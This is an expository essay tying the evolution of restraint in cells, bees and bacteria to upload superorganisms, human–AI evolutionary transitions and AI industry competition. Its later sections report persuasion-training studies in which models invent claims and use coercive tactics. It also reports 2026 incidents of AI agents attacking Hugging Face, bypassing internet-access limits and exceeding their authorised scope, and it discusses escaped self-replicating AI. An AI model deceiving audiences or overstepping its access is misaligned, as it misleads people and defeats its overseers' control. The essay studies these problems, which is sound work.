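Most bodies have a different safeguard: they grow from a single cell. Suppose mutant cells that divide too fast come to make up 10% of an animal's cells. If each of its offspring grew from a large random sample of its cells, all of them would start with about 10% mutants, which would then multiply further. If each grew from one cell, nine in ten offspring would have no mutants. The tenth would consist entirely of mutants, with no normal cells to exploit, and would probably die young.

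Single-cell starts may have become a safeguard against conflict partly by accident. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* argues that releasing single cells is often the best way for a parent group to stay as large as possible and keep the benefits of size. If so, single-cell starts could have evolved without any conflict to control. They would still limit conflict once they existed, but they would be weaker evidence that evolution reliably produces remedies for conflict within groups.

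### Why honeybees destroy each other's eggs

Insect colonies often depend on policing, in which members of a group remove the gain from selfish reproduction inside it. In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can have sons by laying unfertilised eggs. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* describes how workers remove other workers' eggs or attack workers whose ovaries are developing.

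Biologists explain this partly by relatedness, the chance that a relative has inherited the same copy of a given gene. A worker gets half her genes from her mother, the queen, and half from her father.

- Her own son gets half her genes, so her relatedness to him is 0.5.
- Her brother has no father, but he has an even chance of sharing each gene she got from their mother. Her relatedness to him is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
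- A full sister has the same chance of sharing the mother's genes, and shares all the father's, because a male has only one set to pass on. That gives 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. A half-sister with a different father shares only 0.25.

If the queen has mated with k males who each father an equal number of workers, a worker's average relatedness to her sisters is 0.25 + 0.5/k. Her average relatedness to her sisters' sons is half that, or 0.125 + 0.25/k.

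| Number of the queen's mates | Worker's own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker is always most closely related to her own sons. But when the queen has more than two mates, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so selection can favour workers who destroy each other's eggs. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males.

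Workers who lay eggs do less work, so the colony raises fewer young. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports that workers police each other to make the colony more efficient, and not purely because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons.

Policing can evolve even in a colony with one father if selfish workers reduce the colony's efficiency enough. When the queen has one mate, a worker's relatedness is 0.375 to another worker's son and 0.25 to a queen's son, so another worker's son is worth 1.5 queen's sons to that worker. Selection then favors policing only if each worker's son the colony raises reduces the number of queen's sons by more than 1.5. With ten mates, the threshold falls to 0.6.

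Besides removing workers' eggs, policing seems to deter workers from laying them. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared ten species of wasps and bees in a 2006 paper, *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, and found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where policing was more effective. A worker whose eggs will almost certainly be destroyed does better by helping to raise the queen's young. Other differences between the species could account for some of the pattern.

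Close kinship can restrain competition without policing. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* notes that helping siblings is strongly associated with monogamy, which makes siblings more closely related. When a queen has ten mates instead of one, her daughters have less reason to help each other and more reason to police each other. The human equivalent of the single-mate colony would be a community whose members share the same values, and the equivalent of the ten-mate colony would be one whose members have different values but enforce common rules.

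### Groups of bacteria in the laboratory

In the wild, the effects of competition within groups are hard to separate from those of competition between groups. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment that separated the two, using two strains of bacteria. The strains were genetically identical except that one glowed green and the other red, and the green strain happened to grow faster.

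The researchers put equal numbers of both strains into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they kept 30 of the 60 communities and discarded the rest. In one version they picked the survivors at random, and in another they picked those closest to an even mix, which looked yellow. Each survivor then seeded two new communities with about 100 cells each.

After 35 rounds, or about ten weeks, only green bacteria remained in every community under random picking, while both colours remained where the researchers had picked for yellow. Green cells still grew faster inside each well, but communities where they became too common left no successors.

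The result shows that competition between groups can counteract competition inside them. The effect depends heavily on what determines which groups survive, since communities in the random version died and reproduced just as often. The restraint also came from outside, as the red and green cells had not evolved a way to keep the balance themselves, though Rainey expects they eventually would.

An earlier experiment got further. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can evolve to produce a glue that holds cells together in a floating mat, where they get more oxygen. Some descendants, called "cheats", save energy by not making glue while the mat still supports them, but the mat falls apart if there are too many of them. In 2014, Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues made mats compete to survive and produce new mats. In one treatment they removed the cheats at each round, and in another they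 used cheats to start the next generation, much as an animal uses eggs and sperm.

The mats that reproduced through cheats evolved a genetic switch between the two forms. They became better at surviving and reproducing as groups, while their individual cells became worse at multiplying. Mats from which the researchers removed the cheats did not develop this way. So a selfish type can sometimes become useful to the whole if the whole can reproduce only through it.

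The experiment's wider relevance is uncertain. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Tuning of Proto-Developmental Life Cycles* points out that the cycle works because cheats change their surroundings in ways that favour cooperators again, and that nobody knows how common such conditions are elsewhere. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), including Hammerschmidt and Rainey, also see limits to the idea that a group's fitness separates from that of its cells.

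### When restraint fails

Some selfish genes evade suppression by the rest of the genome. Male house mice with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype pass it to roughly 90% of their offspring instead of half. Males with two copies die early or are sterile. The haplotype has lasted for a very long time without taking over or disappearing.

Cancer is a failure of restraint among cells. A mutation lets a cell keep dividing despite signals to stop, and its descendants spread through the body. Most tumours die with their host, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a few, in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, whose living cells pass from one animal to another. The canine cancer has outlived the dog in which it began by thousands of years, and its cells have kept evolving as a separate lineage.

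Cancer is most common in people who are past the usual age for having children. One explanation is that selection does little to preserve defences that fail only after an animal has finished raising its young. If that is right, the body restrains its cells best at the ages when this mattered most in competition with other bodies.

### What carries over to a singleton

The biological cases suggest that competition can be suppressed without a ruler. No single gene controls fair meiosis, and honeybee workers police one another without orders. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for something similar, such as a shared moral code. People who favour agreements among many powers can also cite honeybees as a precedent.

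But *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa* reports that dominant individuals or specialised members often do the policing in animal groups. Even where all members take part, they live close together. A honeybee can inspect an egg a few centimetres away, but nobody could watch a colony around another star that closely.

A more serious problem is that these restraints evolved because groups competed. A honeybee colony whose workers stopped policing would raise fewer young, and better-policed colonies would gradually replace it. A singleton has no competitors, so nothing would replace it if its restraints weakened. It would resemble Rainey's randomly chosen communities, where keeping the strains in balance brought no advantage and the faster-growing strain took over.

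Because a singleton would have no rivals, neither its upkeep nor its policies would face outside pressure. It could therefore support music and leisure without falling behind.

A singleton would have to rely on foresight instead of selection. That is possible because its members, unlike bacteria, could notice a weakness and repair it. Competition among local governments might help, but it wouldn't test the authority above them.

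In every known transition, competition continued at a higher level. Cells cooperate inside animals that hunt one another, and honeybees cooperate inside colonies that rob each other's honey. Biology therefore has no known example of competition ending altogether, which fits Bostrom's claim that selection returns among whatever units remain independent. His case for a singleton depends on it having no competitors at a higher level, at least until it encounters an alien civilization.

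Even if a group completely suppressed competition among its members, that would not guarantee that anything worthwhile survived. Selection among honeybee colonies favours whatever makes colonies multiply, and the workers' happiness matters only if it contributes to that. Bostrom would regard a civilisation of unconscious modules as a catastrophe even if the modules never competed with one another. The evolutionary record is good evidence that groups can restrain their members, but much weaker evidence that they do so for the members' benefit.

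### Copies that act as one

Uploads could form larger wholes far more easily than bees did. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members are willing to die for shared aims. He argues that competition would favour these groups because they could do things that self-interested uploads would resist.

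One advantage is that a superorganism could always work at its best. It could save the state of a rested, alert worker, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start another from the same state. If an ordinary worker averaged 40% of its peak output after counting time lost to sleep and boredom, this would make the same hardware 2.5 times as productive. Shulman thinks the gain could be severalfold for short tasks. A superorganism could also try a teaching method or software change on thousands of copies, keep those that performed best and delete the others.

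Some people might agree to this, though not everyone would. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a day. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. As with Hanson's low-wage uploads, a few willing people would be enough, because they could be copied without limit.

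Regular deletion would also keep copies loyal. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per day of losing its commitment to the group. After a year, only about 2.5% of the copies left running would still be committed. If the group instead replaced every copy daily from the original saved state, about 99% would be committed at any time. The saved state works much like the single cell from which a body grows, since each new generation starts without the changes that built up in the last one.

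A superorganism could be a frightening rival because it could make threats that a society of individuals couldn't match. Shulman describes two powers that can each destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would see that as a disaster. A superorganism that could double its numbers every week would recover in about 23 days once it had the hardware, and its members would consider the deaths no worse than the usual deletions.

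The same abilities could help end competition. A government could staff its army and police with copies of one trusted person, and might assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman says it could use these copies to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. He concludes that superorganisms make a singleton easier to form, which reduces the danger from uncontrolled competition but increases the danger from a singleton with bad values.

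He also explains how rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside a program that all sides could examine. Any member could raise an alarm, but only through short public messages, so that no one could smuggle out military secrets. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would erase what they had learned. As in a honeybee colony with many fathers, members with different interests would have a reason to watch each other.

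Hanson disagrees with much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that the parts of successful systems share values closely on a small scale but much less on a large one. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. Shulman seems to him to treat a mind's values as a small file that is easy to copy. In a large mind, values may be mixed up with everything else, and parts that adapt to different work may develop different values that are hard to detect and correct.

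Hanson adds that constant resets would slow innovation. A group that allowed only brief copies of one central mind would have to use the copy that was best on average, and a specialist might do better at every job. He thinks ordinary property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits anyway. For example, an upload could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He expects uploads to form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but sees no reason to expect one that covers a civilisation.

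His objection is strong for work that is varied and keeps changing. It is weaker for guards, who might need to do only one job well and whose loyalty might matter more to a government than their inventiveness. But even guards would need to learn about new methods of evasion, and every update to the saved state could introduce a flaw into all of them.

### Humans and AI as parts of one individual

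The biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that as humans and AI come to depend on each other, they could start to function as parts of a single individual on which selection acts.

A partnership between humans and AI would join unrelated members, like the one that produced the complex cell, so close kinship couldn't hold it together. The partners would need to reproduce together, so that each did well only if the other did. Rainey (2023) suggests this could happen if society required everyone to carry an AI device and gave each child one with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children than others, selection would act on the combination.

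That process would be slow, because a small growth advantage takes thousands of years to spread at the pace of human generations. Long before then, people could change the rule about which device a child receives, or the devices could change beyond recognition. Rainey also worries that someone could deliberately manipulate such a system, which seems a more immediate danger than natural selection among families.

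Rainey's 2026 paper describes a faster possibility, in which the new individuals are businesses. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and methods of making decisions in an AI system, it could copy that system into a new firm with new staff. The new firm would resemble its parent, which would remove one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for thinking that firms evolve so little. Rainey expects that such firms would tend to select, train and keep people who complied with the AI's routines.

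He warns that the lineage that starts a transition may not end up in control. When complex cells evolved, one of the original partners gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Humans could similarly become essential but subordinate, even though they created AI.

A press release about the 2025 article, published by the German science news service idw, offers some reassurance that many past transitions led to more complex and stable forms of organisation despite a loss of autonomy. But a whole can be stable while its members live poorly. It is also unclear what sort of individual humans and AI would form together. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual without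 being a single mind. A firm that reproduced through its AI might be a unit of selection even though nobody experienced life as that firm.

Szathmáry, who helped found the study of major transitions, fears a transition that excludes humans. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he warns that AI systems able to evolve could replace people or at least dominate them. He and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under absolute, centralised human control. Müller and colleagues, replying to Boudry, defend early regulation by appealing to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against irreversible harm.

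Boudry objects that this principle often ignores the harm done by giving up a useful technology. If self-replicating AI systems escape, he thinks people will need obedient ones to hunt them down. Members of the population would then be policing each other, much as honeybees do in a colony. This would work best if the hunters were not copies of their targets, since copies might share the same flaws and have as little reason to stop each other as a worker bee has to destroy her own eggs.

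## What competition is doing to AI developers and AI systems

Boudry expects AI systems to stay tame as long as people choose which ones to develop and use. People already choose them partly for how well they sell, persuade and hold attention. Researchers have begun to measure how training for those purposes affects a system's honesty.

### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) takes its title from Alexander's essay. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to be truthful.

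For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each picked a version and gave reasons. One training method taught the model to imitate the version that won the most votes. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou then tested the trained models on 1,024 new examples of each kind and used the stronger GPT-4o to flag problems.

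After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
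| Populist language in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. Most of the changes were small in absolute terms, though they sound larger as relative increases. For example, the 39.6% rise in misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches means about 13 pitches in 1,024 instead of 9. The best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, while Llama's posts became more accurate.

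The paper's abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that gave Llama that gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the other method. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by demographic details, such as age and income. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, and populist language by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%.

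Real people also preferred the sales pitches Llama wrote after training to its earlier ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this tested only whether the pitches were appealing. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product listing never mentioned silicone. A real customer who received a case made of something else could return it and leave a bad review, but the simulated customers never saw the product. El and Zou accept that real users might reduce the problem by punishing invented claims.

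### Persuasion without a rival

El and Zou's models learned from contests between two pieces of their own writing, so the experiment shows the effect of training a model to please an audience. Competition between firms is a reason to train models that way, but the experiment did not include it.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect with no rival. Their models played prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and tried to persuade a juror, played by another model, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to spot. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction.

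One juror started with a 10% probability of convicting. The smaller of the two main models raised this by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after 100 training steps. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

Some of these made-up claims may have been honest mistakes, because the models became worse at recognising false claims during training. But teaching them to recognise nearly all such claims barely reduced their use of dishonest and coercive tactics.

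Logical argument, misrepresentation and pressure were all associated with larger shifts in the juror's view, and the reward didn't distinguish between them. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty for 11 dishonest or coercive tactics, both models used them less than half as often. But the smaller model's persuasiveness rose by only 27%, compared with about 75% when it trained without the penalty. Starting with honest examples from a stronger model gave a better compromise between honesty and persuasiveness.

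A firm that used the penalty would therefore have a less persuasive sales agent than a rival that didn't. It would be at a disadvantage, like the garment maker who wants to pay higher wages, unless customers noticed the rival's lies and went elsewhere.

Other experiments suggest that lying doesn't always help. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents that were allowed to deceive lied more but didn't win more often. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of one kind of reward training. The effect is real in some settings, but its size in an ordinary market is not yet known.

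### Agents that share a resource

AI systems can also harm each other's users without deceiving anyone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which programs competing to collect training data sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that many experiments on this problem build on. In one version, five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to that limit, so each agent can catch 10 tons a month forever. If they take 12 tons each, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, which is not enough for everyone to take 12 again.

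The agents choose their catches privately, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on similar problems with a pasture and a river. GPT-4o did best, but kept the resource going for a full year in only 53% of runs. Most models never managed it. These models are now old, so their failure rates say little about current ones, but the experiments also identified several things that helped or harmed cooperation:

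- Conversation reduced overuse by 21%, and most of it was negotiation.
- Many agents failed because they didn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. Resources lasted significantly longer when the instructions asked agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.
- A selfish newcomer who hadn't seen the group's earlier discussions lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

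Agents can also know how to save a group and decline to do it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write fishing rules and vote on them. In the hardest version, the fishery couldn't support all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would remove a member, but almost never passed them. That looks like a failure if survival is the only goal, but the agents may also have been keeping a value that a more ruthless group would have given up.

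Willis and colleagues came closer to studying selection. They had three recent models write strategies for shared-resource games and instructed them to favour either the group or themselves. They then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instructions of more successful users. In larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and left the population with poor results.

One of their games shows why group size matters. Each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a fund that doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among all players. If everybody contributes, each player gets two units, and if nobody does, each keeps one. Contributors get back half of their own unit in a group of four, but only about 3% of it in a group of 64.

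Users in the simulation were only slightly more likely to copy those who had done better. They would copy an equally successful user half the time, and one who had done better by a tenth of the possible range about 52.5% of the time. Small differences can add up over many rounds, just as a 1% disadvantage in growth does.

However, the agents were anonymous and couldn't talk to each other, so they lacked much of what had helped the GovSim agents and the fishers of Alanya. Willis and colleagues say their simulation shows where imitation would lead but not how long it would take to get there.

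### Why firms might race at a loss

AI developers know who their main rivals are and can talk to them, but that may not be enough to prevent a race between them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

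A simplified example shows how firms could keep racing even when they expect to lose money by it. Suppose the winner gains $100 billion, and AGI brings a 30% risk of a catastrophe that would cost every firm $60 billion, whoever causes it. With n equally matched firms, each expects a net gain of 0.7 × 100/n − 0.3 × 60, in billions of dollars.

| Number of firms | Expected result for each firm that races | Expected result for a firm that drops out |
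| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | +$17 billion | −$18 billion |
| 3 | +$5.3 billion | −$18 billion |
| 4 | −$0.5 billion | −$18 billion |
| 10 | −$11 billion | −$18 billion |

When four or more firms compete, all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out still faces the risk of catastrophe and gives up its chance of winning. Even if leaving cut that risk from 30% to 28%, the firm would expect to lose $16.8 billion, so it stays.

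Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use "critical market size" for the number of firms at which the expected result turns negative. In this example, it falls between three and four firms, but the figures are invented and the example holds the risk constant. In their model, dividing the same total resources among more firms also raises the risk, because each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed.

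Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that extra resources may help when there are few firms, because they can then pursue both safety and speed. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

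An earlier model by one of the same economists has different implications for how many firms there should be. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the risk depends on the least careful developer. A firm with stricter safeguards than its rivals lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all firms end up with equally loose safeguards. Recklessness is usually worst with two firms. A slight loosening of safeguards improves a firm's chance of winning nearly three times as much against one rival as against nine.

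In both models, a single developer is safer than several, but merging ten firms into two improves safety in only one of them. The effect of a merger depends on whether firms are mainly dividing scarce resources or mainly trying to gain a small advantage over each other. A single developer would, however, bring back the danger of concentrated power.

### When rivals might slow down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm could make everyone safer by committing to slower development, if its rivals believed the commitment. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms might slow down out of self-interest alone.

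In this model of two competing firms, safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can race, pause or choose any speed in between, and can see what the other is doing. They race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable.

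Suppose two firms are level with safety research, and their profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced ahead of it and by 6% if both kept pace with it. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, keeping pace is better for both firms only if racing brings a risk equivalent to at least 4% a year, the difference between the two growth rates. The public might want them to slow down at a much lower risk, since a disaster could do far more damage to other people than the firms' profits are worth.

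Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm can build a larger lead before its rivals respond if they can see only the models it has released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress openness about what firms have developed internally. In the middle range of risk, public promises might also help, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### What the firms did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race models predict this reasoning, and the change removed the kind of commitment that might have persuaded rivals to slow down.

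In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to "pace the frontier" so that safety research and institutions could catch up. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits.

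That suspicion could be right even if a firm sincerely wants to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm with no special concern for the public may still support common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The same rules could also keep out new competitors.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its own models. Later that month, six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. In that respect, it resembles the fish farmers' pact before anyone had found a way to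 enforce it.

Yet OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it announced a broader pause, which the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes to an agent that got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

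These decisions count against the claim that competition prevents a leading developer from stopping. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act. Agents that break into other companies' systems can bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and few businesses want a model that goes beyond its instructions. This kind of pressure made airlines safer, and it supports Boudry and Friederich's view that developers will weed out dangerous systems. A firm would find it harder to hold back a model that served its customers well while harming everyone else.

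OpenAI's software refused to let El and Zou train one of its models on election material, but it didn't similarly restrict training for sales or social media attention. This small example suggests that firms may be more willing to prevent a political scandal than slight exaggeration in advertising.

### A few firms over a few years

Anthropic's policy change looks more like a value being suppressed than replaced. Its chief executive still argues for a slower pace, but the company is less willing to slow down alone. An agreement among rivals might therefore lead the company to restore its pledge.

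A few years of data can hardly show whether less cautious developers are replacing cautious ones. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and caution makes one of them shrink by 10% relative to the other each year. After five years, the cautious firm would still have 37% of their combined business, and a single popular product could hide the difference. If the disadvantage were 1% a year, both firms' leaders, owners and policies could change many times before it had much effect.

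AI models might change faster than the firms that make them. Dishonest behavior could pass from one release to the next and grow stronger. The persuasion experiments don't test this, because they trained models for a single task and didn't track later releases. Willis and colleagues followed many rounds of imitation, but only in a simulation where nobody could change the rules.

The experiments support one premise of the selection argument, that rewarding success can spread traits nobody asked for. They don't show that developers would leave those traits uncorrected over many generations of models. Wei and colleagues removed more than half of the misconduct, though they had to accept a less persuasive model. Outsiders could check whether firms keep making that choice by giving every new release the same honesty tests and comparing the results with each firm's growth.
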